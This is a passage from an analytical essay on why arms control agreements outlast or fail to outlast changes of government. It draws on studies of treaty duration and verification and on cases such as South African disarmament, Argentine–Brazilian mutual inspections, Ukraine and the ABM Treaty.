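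They also found that countries are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than other organisations. That is mildly encouraging for verification, because it suggests intrusive rules do not drive members away. But governments that dislike such rules may never join, and the data cover only those that did.

About half of the countries that withdraw from an organisation later rejoin it. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, in the 1980s and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018 under Donald Trump, rejoined in 2023 under Joe Biden, and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. The last three decisions each followed a change of the party in power in Washington. When one party takes a country out and the other brings it back, the theory of repeated turnover predicts odds of survival that are too low, because membership can resume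 after it ends.

International organisations differ from weapons bans, most importantly in what happens when a country returns. A country can resume its seat at UNESCO after five years away, but after five years outside a weapons ban it may come back with the weapon, or refuse to come back because it now has one. Its rivals may have armed too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that one country's withdrawal seldom leads others to follow and seldom ends the organisation, although the risk rises when a founding member leaves. They counted only organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings, which excludes New START and every other two-party arms treaty.

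Their finding that withdrawal has not become more common also predates January 2026, when the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies. Only a handful of those are formal intergovernmental organisations, of which the United States belongs to about 90.

### Does the legal form bind later presidents?

An American president can make an international agreement as a treaty, which needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, or as an executive agreement, which usually rests on an ordinary act of Congress. If the harder procedure makes an agreement last longer, negotiators who worry about the next president should insist on it. Nyarko (2019), in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, concluded that treaties last longer than executive agreements.

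He studied 7,966 agreements from 1982 to 2012, using the State Department's annual list of those in force. Only 5% were treaties, and about 20% of all the agreements ended during the period. He compared them by survival analysis, a method from medical research, and treated an agreement's disappearance from the list as its death. His main model has the form

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

Here h(t) is the risk that an agreement of age t ends in a given year, and h₀(t) is that risk for a baseline agreement. The characteristics x include whether the agreement is a treaty, which president signed it, its subject and the partner country. A negative β for treaties means they are less likely to end than otherwise similar executive agreements.

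In the working paper, also called *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of a comparable executive agreement's if they were made when the president had weak support in the Senate (β = −1.315, e^β ≈ 0.27), and about 31% if support was stronger (β = −1.171, e^β ≈ 0.31). Nyarko estimated that a typical agreement had a 15% chance of ending within the whole period if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement.

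Nyarko thinks the Senate procedure works as a signal. It requires time and political favours from a president, so presidents tend to use it only for promises they intend to keep. The slightly larger gap when Senate support was weak fits this idea, but he calls that evidence preliminary because every treaty in the period needed votes from both parties.

Even if he is right, the vote may do little to restrain later presidents. Treaties could last longer only because committed presidents choose them for promises that were already likely to survive. Insisting on a Senate vote would then help another government identify a committed president, but it would not make that president's successor more reliable.

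In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019), Koremenos objects that the comparison leaves out how long the parties meant each agreement to last. She points out that many executive agreements are short by design. For example, the United States and Taiwan made four successive deals on surplus farm goods between the mid-1950s and 1967, changing the products and quantities each time. Nyarko's method would record such a series as several agreements ending, although the cooperation continued throughout.

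Her own evidence comes from a random sample of 234 agreements in the United Nations Treaty Series. The United States took part in 76 of them. Its executive agreements were much more likely than its treaties to have a fixed term, and they more often dealt with matters whose future gains and losses were hard to predict. A fixed term can make cooperation possible in such cases because neither side has to accept today's terms forever. The coffee-exporting countries accepted quotas in 1962 partly because they could renegotiate them, and by 1983 Brazil's share had fallen from 39.2% to 30.8%.

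Koremenos adds that an agreement of unlimited duration may last because it requires little. Her 76 cases are too few to show how much of Nyarko's gap would remain after accounting for intended length, but his figures probably exaggerate the effect of legal form because they omit it.

START I, a Senate-approved arms control treaty, is hard to classify in statistics on how long treaties last. It expired, and inspections stopped for fourteen months before New START replaced it. Recording it as either a failure or an uninterrupted success would leave out part of that history.

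Senate approval has not stopped presidents from leaving arms treaties. A comparison of 24 American decisions between 1963 and 2021 gives some idea of when they leave. The United States concluded or extended a treaty in 15 of these decisions, and left or failed to join one in the other nine. The comparison used qualitative comparative analysis, which records whether certain conditions were present in each case and looks for combinations that regularly lead to the same outcome. The four conditions were a Republican president, a strong conservative group in the Senate, a treaty that seemed one-sided, and a date after the Cold War.

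Two combinations of conditions led to rejection or withdrawal. When the president was Republican and the Senate had a strong conservative group, the United States left the INF Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Under Democratic presidents, it failed to join treaties that seemed one-sided, including the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. These two combinations, and two others that led to support, explain 21 of the 24 decisions.

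The remaining three cases are START I, the 2002 agreement on strategic weapons and the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. All three had the same combination of conditions, but two were decisions for a treaty and one was against. The analysis therefore doesn't explain one of only three American withdrawals from treaties already in force. It also leaves out the years in which presidents kept the treaties they inherited, so it cannot show how likely a new president is to withdraw. The four conditions can combine in 16 ways, so 24 cases are few, and six of the combinations never occurred.

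All three withdrawals came under Republican presidents who had succeeded Democrats. The finding that democracies keep their alliances after coalition change is an average over many countries, so these withdrawals do not refute it. But a state negotiating an arms treaty with the United States has more reason to worry about the next election than the average would suggest. The Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the INF Treaty but stayed in it, and the Trump administration later made the same accusation and withdrew.

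### Why the most verified agreements ended

Wan and colleagues describe agreements without oversight as fragile. They sorted the 128 agreements they studied into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body can check what states report. At the second, states report on themselves without any check, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth level has no oversight and is the largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

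This counts agreements signed, not how long they lasted. Its categories are also loose in places. For example, it lists SALT as an achievement of independent inspection, although SALT involved no inspections.

Another team at the same two-day research event at Uppsala University in April 2026 measured verification in more detail. Miars, Riley and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six features. The number of checking mechanisms and the depth of inspectors' access counted most. Next came whether inspections happen automatically and how many stages of a weapon's life they cover. The independence of inspectors and provisions for national technical means counted less. These are some of the scores, rounded to whole numbers:

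| Agreement | Verification score | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 59 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START | 57 | Expired in 2026 |
| INF Treaty | 54 | Ended after US withdrawal in 2019 |
| JCPOA | 49 | Defunct; US left in 2018 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 | In force without the United States and Russia |
| BWC | 19 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | In force |

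The four agreements with the highest scores have all ended or collapsed, while the three with the lowest scores in the table are still in force. Different weights would change the scores, and Miars and colleagues built a tool that lets readers try their own. But modest changes to the weights would not close the gap between New START and the BWC.

Governments may demand inspections mainly from states they expect to cheat, as Vaynman's theory predicts. Treaties with inspections could then end sooner even if inspections don't shorten a treaty's life, just as patients in intensive care die more often than other hospital patients because they were sicker when they arrived. By contrast, the Seabed Treaty, which forbids putting nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, could survive with weak verification because few governments had much wish to put them there.

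Mistrust explains the high scores in all four cases better than "political symmetry", the explanation Miars and colleagues give. By this they mean that the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand inspections of each other. Symmetry fits the three treaties between Washington and Moscow, but not the JCPOA, under which inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear programme but not America's.

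Treaties between two parties are also easier to end. If each member has a 1% chance of leaving in any year, a two-party treaty has about a 2% chance of ending each year and an even chance of ending within 35 years. A treaty with 190 members would lose about two a year and remain in force. The ABM Treaty, which had two parties and no inspections, ended, while the CWC, which has many parties and a permanent inspectorate, has survived. The number of parties predicts both outcomes, but if inspections made treaties more likely to end, we would expect the reverse.

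But the number of parties cannot be the whole explanation. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT since the treaty took effect in 1970, in several thousand country-years of membership. If the United States and Russia had been as unlikely in any given year to leave their two-party treaties, those treaties could have been expected to last for centuries. Members of the large treaties must also have had less reason to leave, or more to lose by leaving.

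Only two of the four agreements, START I and New START, ended because their fixed terms ran out. The INF Treaty had unlimited duration, and the United States left the JCPOA after about two years. If we look at the whole relationship, as Koremenos advises, intensive verification between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia was fairly durable, although it has now stopped. Inspectors from each side visited the other's sites for about three decades under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, apart from the gap after START I.

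The four agreements also provide less independent evidence than they seem to. The United States was a party to all four, and three were with Moscow. A long decline in relations with Russia and a change in Republican attitudes to arms control could explain most of the pattern, whatever effect inspections had.

Weak verification may also help a treaty survive on paper, because governments find it hard to leave over violations they cannot prove. If researchers instead measured how long members obeyed each agreement, the weakly verified agreements might do much worse, and the BWC certainly would.

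To measure verification's effect on how long agreements last, researchers would need a survival analysis like Nyarko's, restricted to arms agreements, that controls for the number of parties, the intended term and how hostile the parties were when they signed. Thirty-one agreements are probably too few for such an analysis. The present evidence rules out the claim that the best-inspected agreements last longest, but inspections may still have prolonged each of those agreements.

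### Did the NPT prevent anything?

A ban can last a long time without changing what anyone does. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Four had them then, and nine have them now. As CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* explains, scholars disagree about how much credit the NPT deserves. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington.)

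Optimists say that IAEA safeguards make cheating easier to detect, and that operators of nuclear power plants press their governments to comply so the plants can keep running. Pessimists answer that countries join the treaty because they have already decided not to build a bomb, so membership shows which countries will abstain but doesn't restrain them. They add that the treaty has no means of enforcement of its own, although other states can use its inspections to decide when to impose sanctions or use force.

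Earlier statistical studies did not settle whether the NPT reduces proliferation. Of the 13 studies covered in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant link. Weapons programmes are secret and successful ones are rare, so a few disputed dates can change a result. A larger problem is that countries choose whether to join, so simply comparing members with non-members is misleading.

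In a 2016 study, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for the fact that countries choose whether to join the NPT. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked very similar in the data, including in this likelihood. According to CSIS, they found that non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year and members had a 1.14% chance, so non-members were nearly six times as likely to pursue them.

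The main objection is that the data cannot show governments' secret intentions. Two countries may have the same wealth, rivals and alliances, but only one may have a leader who intends to build a bomb. That leader has strong reasons to hide this, and may also be less willing to join the treaty. The CSIS analysis therefore concludes that the NPT's effect may be impossible to identify from statistics, because nobody can assign countries to the treaty at random or rerun history without it.

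Fuhrmann and Lupu tested their finding and concluded that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse it. The CSIS author accepts this and calls their work the most credible statistical answer so far. It is reasonable to think the treaty reduced the pursuit of nuclear weapons, but the nearly sixfold difference is much less certain. The estimate is for treaty membership as a whole, so it cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of the legal promise or of pressure from allies.

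The same analysis describes how inspections could hold a country to a promise after a change of leader. One government joins the NPT willingly, and a later one wants the bomb. If the new leaders expel the inspectors, they reveal their plans and invite sanctions or an attack before they have the bomb. They may therefore stay in a treaty that they would not have joined themselves.

Leaders who inherited NPT membership could also provide a better test of the treaty, because they did not choose to join it. Researchers could compare them with new leaders of similar countries outside the treaty. The comparison would still be imperfect, since whatever led a country to join may also affect who comes to power there.

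Even if Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is exactly right, it applies to a ban that can survive some failures. Suppose that 50 states could develop a banned technology and that each has a 1.14% chance of pursuing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none pursues it that year is 0.9886⁵⁰, or about 56%. At the non-members' rate of 6.65%, it would be about 3%.

With nuclear weapons, that improvement is valuable even though it leaves a 44% chance that at least one state is trying to acquire them. A programme usually takes years, other governments may stop it, and a successful one adds one nuclear state. With a self-copying technology, the ban would hold only if other governments stopped every attempt before it succeeded.

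## Nuclear restraints that outlasted the governments that made them

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. Its white-minority government took the bombs apart in secret in 1990 and 1991. The African National Congress (ANC), which earlier white governments had banned, won power in 1994 and has kept the country free of nuclear weapons ever since. Averages across many such cases cannot show what each new government inherited or how easily it could have changed course.

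### How South Africa disarmed

South African scientists began secret research on nuclear explosives for mining in 1971, and the prime minister redirected it to weapons in 1974, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). By November 1989 the country had six complete devices and parts of a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who had become president that September, commissioned a study of how to disarm, and on 26 February 1990 he gave officials a written order to dismantle every device. The pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium for the bombs closed the same month. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991. Technicians returned the last of the melted-down uranium to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation that September, ten days before the country's safeguards agreement took effect.

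De Klerk did not tell the IAEA that the bombs had existed. Stumpf (1995), the official who chaired the dismantling committee, argued that South Africa had no duty to do so because the NPT binds a country only from the day it joins. Workers had emptied and decontaminated the bomb factory by the time the agreement came into force. In September 1992, inspectors reported no evidence that the country's list of nuclear facilities was incomplete. They had worked in South Africa for sixteen months when de Klerk told parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993.

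The inspectors' hardest task was to show that South Africa had not kept any uranium back. Enrichment splits natural uranium into a product rich in uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs, and a much larger quantity of waste. At first the pilot plant's accounts for uranium-235 did not balance, which Stumpf attributed to the waste. More than 270 cylinders of it held far more uranium-235 in total than the highly enriched uranium did, and the operators had not measured it precisely because it was worth so little.

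Inspectors spent 21 months comparing the plant's declared output with its operating records, including those for shutdowns and chemical losses. They separately estimated how much HEU the plant could have made. In September 1993 the IAEA judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amounts were right, which is less than proof. A discrepancy at a second plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, was still unresolved.

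The inspectors also compared the identification numbers on surviving weapon parts with the logbooks. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the first device, which South Africa had kept for a demonstration test, and officials had finished destroying most of the classified papers the day before de Klerk's speech. The inspectors then recommended destroying more, including drawings and parts that could reveal the design. They wanted the archive records kept for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroyed too. Records that prove a programme has ended can also help a later government restart it, so the IAEA gave up some ability to check what the programme had done to make a restart slower.

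In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete. The IAEA and South Africa had agreed that a shaft would count as useless once restoring it would be harder or more expensive than building a new one. Dismantlement that meets this standard keeps a later government from benefiting from the earlier work, but it doesn't prevent that government from starting again.

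### Did the government disarm because it expected to lose power?

Babbage (2004), in *White Elephants*, argues that de Klerk destroyed the bombs mainly to constrain a future ANC government. She borrows the idea from the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who found that new democracies join human rights courts to bind later governments. A government that expects to leave office gives up little by accepting such limits, since its successors will have to live with them. A short time horizon tempts a government to cheat in the repeated game, but here it could have made a lasting restriction easier to accept.

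Babbage's case rests largely on timing and on the weakness of other explanations. De Klerk acted within weeks of taking office. The usual explanation is that the threat had gone, since a 1988 agreement was removing Cuban troops from Angola and the Soviet Union was reducing its support for South Africa's enemies. Babbage replies that the programme was secret and cost only about 70 million rand a year, so a safer South Africa could have kept it. She also argues that if de Klerk wanted to impress the West, ending apartheid would have been enough.

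Her argument has a gap, because we would also expect speed from a president who thought the bombs were useless and wanted to end his country's isolation. Moravcsik's theory also fits awkwardly, because it describes democracies protecting themselves from future dictators, whereas in South Africa an undemocratic government would have been binding a democratic one.

Archives and interviews suggest more mixed motives. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, cite a November 1989 memorandum in which the Atomic Energy Corporation wanted South Africa to join the NPT quickly because the ANC might take over. Niel Barnard, then head of the intelligence service, later said that keeping the weapons from the ANC was an important reason for dismantling them, and mentioned Nelson Mandela's closeness to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. De Klerk never gave this reason, citing instead moral doubts,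 the end of the regional wars and South Africa's return to the international community.

Stumpf denied that de Klerk feared the ANC would misuse the bombs, but said that the transfer of power from a white minority to a black majority was complicated enough without having to hand over nuclear weapons. His account, like Barnard's, ties disarmament to the transition, though without the distrust. The memorandum is the best evidence of the three because it was written at the time, but it records the corporation's view, not the president's. The coming transition was probably one reason for disarming. The evidence doesn't support Babbage's stronger claim that it was the main one, and in September 1989 a full transfer of power was still more than four years away.

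South Africa kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, which is also evidence against the view that it disarmed purely out of fear of the ANC. Stumpf told the Center for Public Integrity that de Klerk's government never considered giving the uranium away (*South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, 2015). Such uranium is usually the slowest part of a bomb to obtain, so a government determined to keep nuclear weapons from its successor would have had good reason to get rid of it, although IAEA inspections would at least have revealed any attempt to divert it.

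### What the ANC inherited

Mandela's cabinet adopted a policy against the spread of weapons of mass destruction on 31 August 1994. It also inherited a 1993 law that made it a crime for any South African to help develop such weapons. The new government had no bombs and no working plant for making weapons-grade uranium, so it gave up very little by keeping these restraints. Some officials also stayed. Stumpf ran the nuclear corporation under both the apartheid and the democratic governments, until 2001.

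South Africa also kept its highly enriched uranium. Some of it went into medical isotopes, but about 220 kilograms remained in 2015, enough for roughly six bombs. In 2007, armed raiders broke into the site where it was stored. Barack Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011, offering American help to turn the stock into reactor fuel. Zuma refused, as his predecessors had. South African officials said that the material was safe and might find new commercial uses, and that the nuclear powers were in no position to lecture them. In 2024 a minister confirmed that the country still had a stockpile and had declared it to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

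De Klerk, Mandela, Thabo Mbeki and Zuma all kept the ban, along with a stockpile of material that would let South Africa build nuclear weapons again sooner. Verification allowed these two policies to coexist. Other countries may dislike the stockpile, but inspectors can check that it is still there.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil both had secret uranium enrichment programmes outside international safeguards, though neither ever built a bomb. Argentina's military rulers announced in November 1983 that they could enrich uranium, weeks before they handed power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. They left this capability to a civilian government, unlike de Klerk, who later destroyed South Africa's before its transition. Brazil's armed forces continued their secret programme after 1985, when José Sarney became the country's first civilian president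 in two decades.

The two countries had already signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980, when generals governed both. Alfonsín and Sarney went much further, inviting each other to the once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988. Their successors, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, made mutual inspection a legal obligation. In 1990 Collor publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug in the Amazon region, apparently for a nuclear test. In July 1991 the two governments banned nuclear explosives of any kind and created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC).

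ABACC sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian plants and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. In December 1991 both countries also agreed to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material, although Argentina did not join the NPT until 1995 and Brazil not until 1998. The IAEA's role matters because two friendly neighbours might ignore each other's violations. Mutual inspections also help because the neighbours know each other's nuclear industries well, and a government that wanted to leave the arrangement would have to expel the inspectors of the country most likely to respond.

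The mutual nuclear inspections that Argentina and Brazil run through their joint agency, ABACC, have survived Argentina's economic collapse in 2001 and many changes of party. The left-wing presidents Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Néstor Kirchner kept them, as did the right-wing presidents Jair Bolsonaro and Javier Milei. Formal inspections began only after years of diplomacy had built trust between the two countries, so they may have lasted as much because the rivalry ended as because of the inspectors. Neither country has had a government that openly sought a bomb since the inspections began, so they have not been tested against one.

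Brazil has accepted this much inspection but resisted more. In 2004 it refused to let the IAEA see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, saying they contained trade secrets, and the two sides agreed on a procedure that kept part of the machinery hidden. Brazil has also long refused the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that gives the IAEA wider access, including to places a country has not declared. Inspectors recall in an oral history from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) that the difficulty of proving South Africa's declaration was complete helped lead to that agreement.

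Brazil has found it easier to keep a moderate system of inspection than to agree to a stricter one. Its officials argue that two sets of inspectors are enough and that the nuclear powers should disarm before others accept new duties, a position Lula's government wrote into its defence strategy in 2008. The navy's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine also gives Brazil a military reason for secrecy. Critics answer that ordinary safeguards are weakest against hidden plants. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, treated the ABACC system as an acceptable substitute when it tightened its rules on enrichment technology.

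### Ukraine and Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and a larger number of short-range ones, but Moscow held the launch codes. The short-range weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992. Leonid Kravchuk, Ukraine's first president, agreed that month that the country would join the NPT without nuclear weapons, but parliament attached conditions, and many members wanted payment and security guarantees first.

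Van Wyk and Möser attribute Ukraine's disarmament to its lack of money and means to maintain the weapons, while Babbage stresses severe pressure from the United States and Russia. Both explanations can be true, since a country that could not easily keep the warheads would have struggled to resist that pressure. In January 1994 Kravchuk, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed on a deal in which Ukraine's compensation included reactor fuel for its power stations. Leonid Kuchma, who defeated Kravchuk in an election that summer, carried out the deal, and the last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

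On 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the NPT, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Budapest Memorandum. They promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it, but did not promise to defend it. If Ukraine were attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, they would seek action by the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

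Ukraine had therefore traded a concession it could not quickly reverse for promises that a later Russian government could break in a day. After 2014 some members of parliament proposed leaving the NPT. Shortly before the 2022 invasion President Volodymyr Zelensky questioned whether the Budapest bargain still held. In October 2024 he said that Ukraine's choices were nuclear weapons or NATO membership, then added that it was choosing NATO. Ukraine has stayed in the treaty through several changes of president, a revolution and Russia's breach of the assurances it gave in return.

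Ukraine could not have used the warheads just by keeping them. It would also have needed to replace the Russian controls and maintain ageing weapons, perhaps under sanctions from the countries that later armed it. To build a weapon today, it would first need fissile material, since it has no enrichment plant and gave up its last highly enriched uranium in 2012. Inspections have also protected Ukraine against accusations. When Russia claimed in 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a radioactive bomb, Ukraine invited the IAEA to the places Russia had named, and the inspectors found no sign of undeclared activity.

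Kazakhstan inherited about 1,400 long-range warheads and sent the last of them to Russia in 1995. President Nursultan Nazarbayev had closed the main Soviet test site in 1991, after mass protests over decades of fallout. In 1994 American teams flew out about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that Soviet managers had left at a factory. Kazakhstan received security assurances like Ukraine's, and Russia has not invaded it. But Nazarbayev remained president until 2019 and passed the office to an ally. Kazakhstan's record is calmer than Ukraine's partly because changes of government have tested it much less.

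### The halt to American nuclear tests

The United States has not set off a nuclear test explosion since 23 September 1992. Congress began the halt by attaching it to a spending bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed reluctantly. President Clinton extended the halt and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but in 1999 the treaty got only 48 of the 67 Senate votes it needed. The 1992 law barred tests after September 1996 unless another country tested, which India and Pakistan did in 1998. Since then, the halt has been a policy that any president could end.

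Presidents of both parties kept the US moratorium on nuclear testing. The weapons laboratories checked the warheads with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and told each president that they still worked. Resuming tests would also have encouraged other countries to test, and the United States had more to lose from that than most because it already had data from over a thousand explosions.

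The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and the United States is one of those that have not. But its monitoring network is already running, with more than 300 stations that detect tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. Very small explosions are harder to detect, particularly in a large underground cavity, and the treaty's on-site inspections cannot begin until it is in force. *The Irreversibility Paradox* (Rodgers and Williams, 2023) notes that whether verification was good enough was a major issue in the Senate's 1999 debate on the treaty.

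On 30 October 2025 Donald Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, an American arms control official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in June 2020. China denied it, and the head of the test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation said its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion. The network cannot reliably detect very small explosions, so its data cannot settle whether China conducted one.

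No test explosion seems to have followed, since Dodge was still calling in 2026 for the ability to carry one out. Neither the Senate nor the Shenzhen summit has made the halt binding, so it still depends on the president, and the current one has said publicly that he wants to test.

### Legal permanence and physical destruction

Rodgers and Williams use "irreversibility" for how far a restriction limits a state's capacity to rearm. It has legal, political and technical parts, and each is a matter of degree. Their paradox is that governments want restrictions to last but are reluctant to accept any that they could not escape if the world became more dangerous. Withdrawal clauses are the usual compromise. The legal barrier and the physical one can be very different in height:

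| Case | Legal way back | What a new government would have | What it would have to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Leave the NPT on three months' notice; repeal the 1993 law | About 220 kg of HEU in 2015 | Weapons, designs and a test site |
| Brazil | Leave the NPT and the agreement with Argentina | Enrichment plants and trained staff | Bomb-grade uranium and weapons |
| Ukraine | Leave the NPT on three months' notice | Reactors and a missile industry | Enrichment or reprocessing plants, then weapons |
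| US testing | A presidential order and money from Congress | Weapons, laboratories and the Nevada site | Test equipment and lost skills |

The American halt has the weakest legal basis of these restraints and has lasted 34 years. The fading skills that Dodge complains about may have prolonged the halt, but they also give its opponents an argument for ending it.

Rodgers and Williams conclude that more flexible agreements last longer, but their six cases do not support this well. Of the six, only the BWC was still in force and working reasonably well, and it has the same withdrawal clause as the INF Treaty, which ended. The least binding case, the unilateral American and Soviet promises of 1991, also eroded. The study better supports its other conclusion, that whether a state uses the exits it has depends on politics.

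Even the destruction of weapons material can become a political dispute. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium by turning it into reactor fuel. When the American fuel plant ran far over budget, the Obama administration planned to dilute the plutonium and bury it instead. Russia objected that somebody could dig it up again and suspended the agreement in 2016. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Rodgers and Williams that halts to plutonium production have lasted because nobody needs more plutonium. If he is right, a restraint that looks permanent may end when demand returns.

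South Africa could convince others that it had disarmed because every bomb needed uranium from one known plant. Inspectors could not confirm that officials had burned every copy of the drawings, but nobody could build a bomb from drawings alone. With a self-copying technology, one surviving copy could be enough to restore the capability, and inspectors might have no scarce material to count.

### Why later governments kept the restraints

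The simplest explanation for why these restraints lasted is that later governments had no use for the weapons. This fits South Africa after the war in Angola, and Argentina and Brazil once they had stopped being rivals. In *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb* (2001), Liberman finds the timing of South Africa's main decisions consistent with changes in its security, but he considers the original threat remote and the bombs of limited use against it. The explanation fits Ukraine less well, since its restraint continued after the threat returned. By then Ukraine had no quick way to build a bomb, and it depended on allies who opposed its having one.

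American pressure had its clearest success in Ukraine, where Russia was pressing for the same outcome. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that sanctions and inducements work better when the great powers act together. Some researchers also credit American threats with South Africa's disarmament, but Babbage notes that much of the evidence comes from one South African academic. Later American pressure failed to get the uranium removed from South Africa or to persuade Brazil to accept the Additional Protocol. Pressure also can't explain why the United States stopped its own nuclear tests.

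Norms, shared beliefs about what a respectable state does, might explain that halt better. Each year without a nuclear explosion makes any later one look more like a breach, even without a binding treaty. The ANC had also campaigned against the apartheid government's bomb for years before it governed. But it is hard to separate a norm from self-interest when both favor the same choice, as they did for the ANC, which wanted South Africa to lead the non-nuclear countries.

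Etel Solingen explains nuclear policy by the domestic groups that support a government. Leaders who want trade and foreign investment tend to see a bomb programme as an expensive obstacle, while nationalists who favour state industry see it as a source of prestige and jobs. De Klerk fits the first type, as do Menem and Collor, who opened their economies and signed the 1991 agreements. Liberman finds South Africa's record consistent with this kind of explanation, and thinks politicians mattered more than the nuclear bureaucracy. But Alfonsín and Sarney began the mutual visits before the economic opening. The theory explains the survival of these restraints less well than their founding, since later left-wing governments that favoured a larger state kept ABACC.

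Jacques Hymans argues in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that the decision to seek the bomb depends on the beliefs of individual leaders. Leaders seek it, he argues, when they see their nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as that enemy's equal or better. The first belief produces fear and the second pride, and few leaders hold both. Hymans measured these beliefs from leaders' speeches in France, India, Argentina and Australia, which makes his theory easier to test than one that relies on judgements made after the event. He concluded that Argentina's military rulers had not been seeking a bomb. If he is right, ABACC did more to end suspicion between Argentina and Brazil than to end an Argentine weapons programme.

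According to his theory, nuclear restraint usually survives a change of government because most new leaders do not want the bomb. But a long series of such leaders is little evidence of what will happen when one who does want it takes office. That leader's options will depend largely on how much of the old capability is left.

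## Nuclear and weapons limits that ended, and what ended them

In December 2001, eleven months after taking office, President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice that the United States was leaving the ABM Treaty, which had restricted defences against long-range missiles since 1972. The change of government is the obvious explanation. A weapons limit can also end because the threat has changed, because one side seems to have cheated, or because the agreement's legal form makes it easy to leave. Most endings involve several of these causes. A rough way to weigh each cause is to ask whether the limit would probably have survived without it.

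### The ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty, as amended in 1974, allowed each side one site with up to 100 interceptor missiles and forbade a defence of the whole country. Its negotiators feared that a well-defended country might be tempted to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. But the treaty also barred the United States from defending itself against a small attack by a third country. That began to look like a serious drawback in August 1998, when North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan. In 1999 President Clinton signed a law that called for a limited national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. He asked Russia to amend the treaty, Russia refused, and in September 2000 he left the decision on deployment to his successor.

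Bush had campaigned for missile defence. He had much the same evidence about foreign missiles as Clinton, although the attacks of 11 September 2001 made Congress less willing to oppose him. The change of president therefore probably determined when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended, and perhaps whether it ended at all. A Democratic president would have kept asking Russia to amend the treaty, and might eventually have had to decide whether to withdraw.

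Cheating had little to do with the end of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The clearest violation was a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The Soviet foreign minister admitted in 1989 that the radar breached the treaty, and the Soviet Union agreed to tear it down. The United States stayed in the treaty throughout that dispute. When it announced its withdrawal in 2001, it did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty.

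The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had a strong legal form by American standards, since the Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. But its terms let either party withdraw, and the US Constitution does not specify who can decide to do so. Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued President George W. Bush for withdrawing without Congress's approval. A federal judge dismissed the case in December 2002, six months after the treaty had ended.

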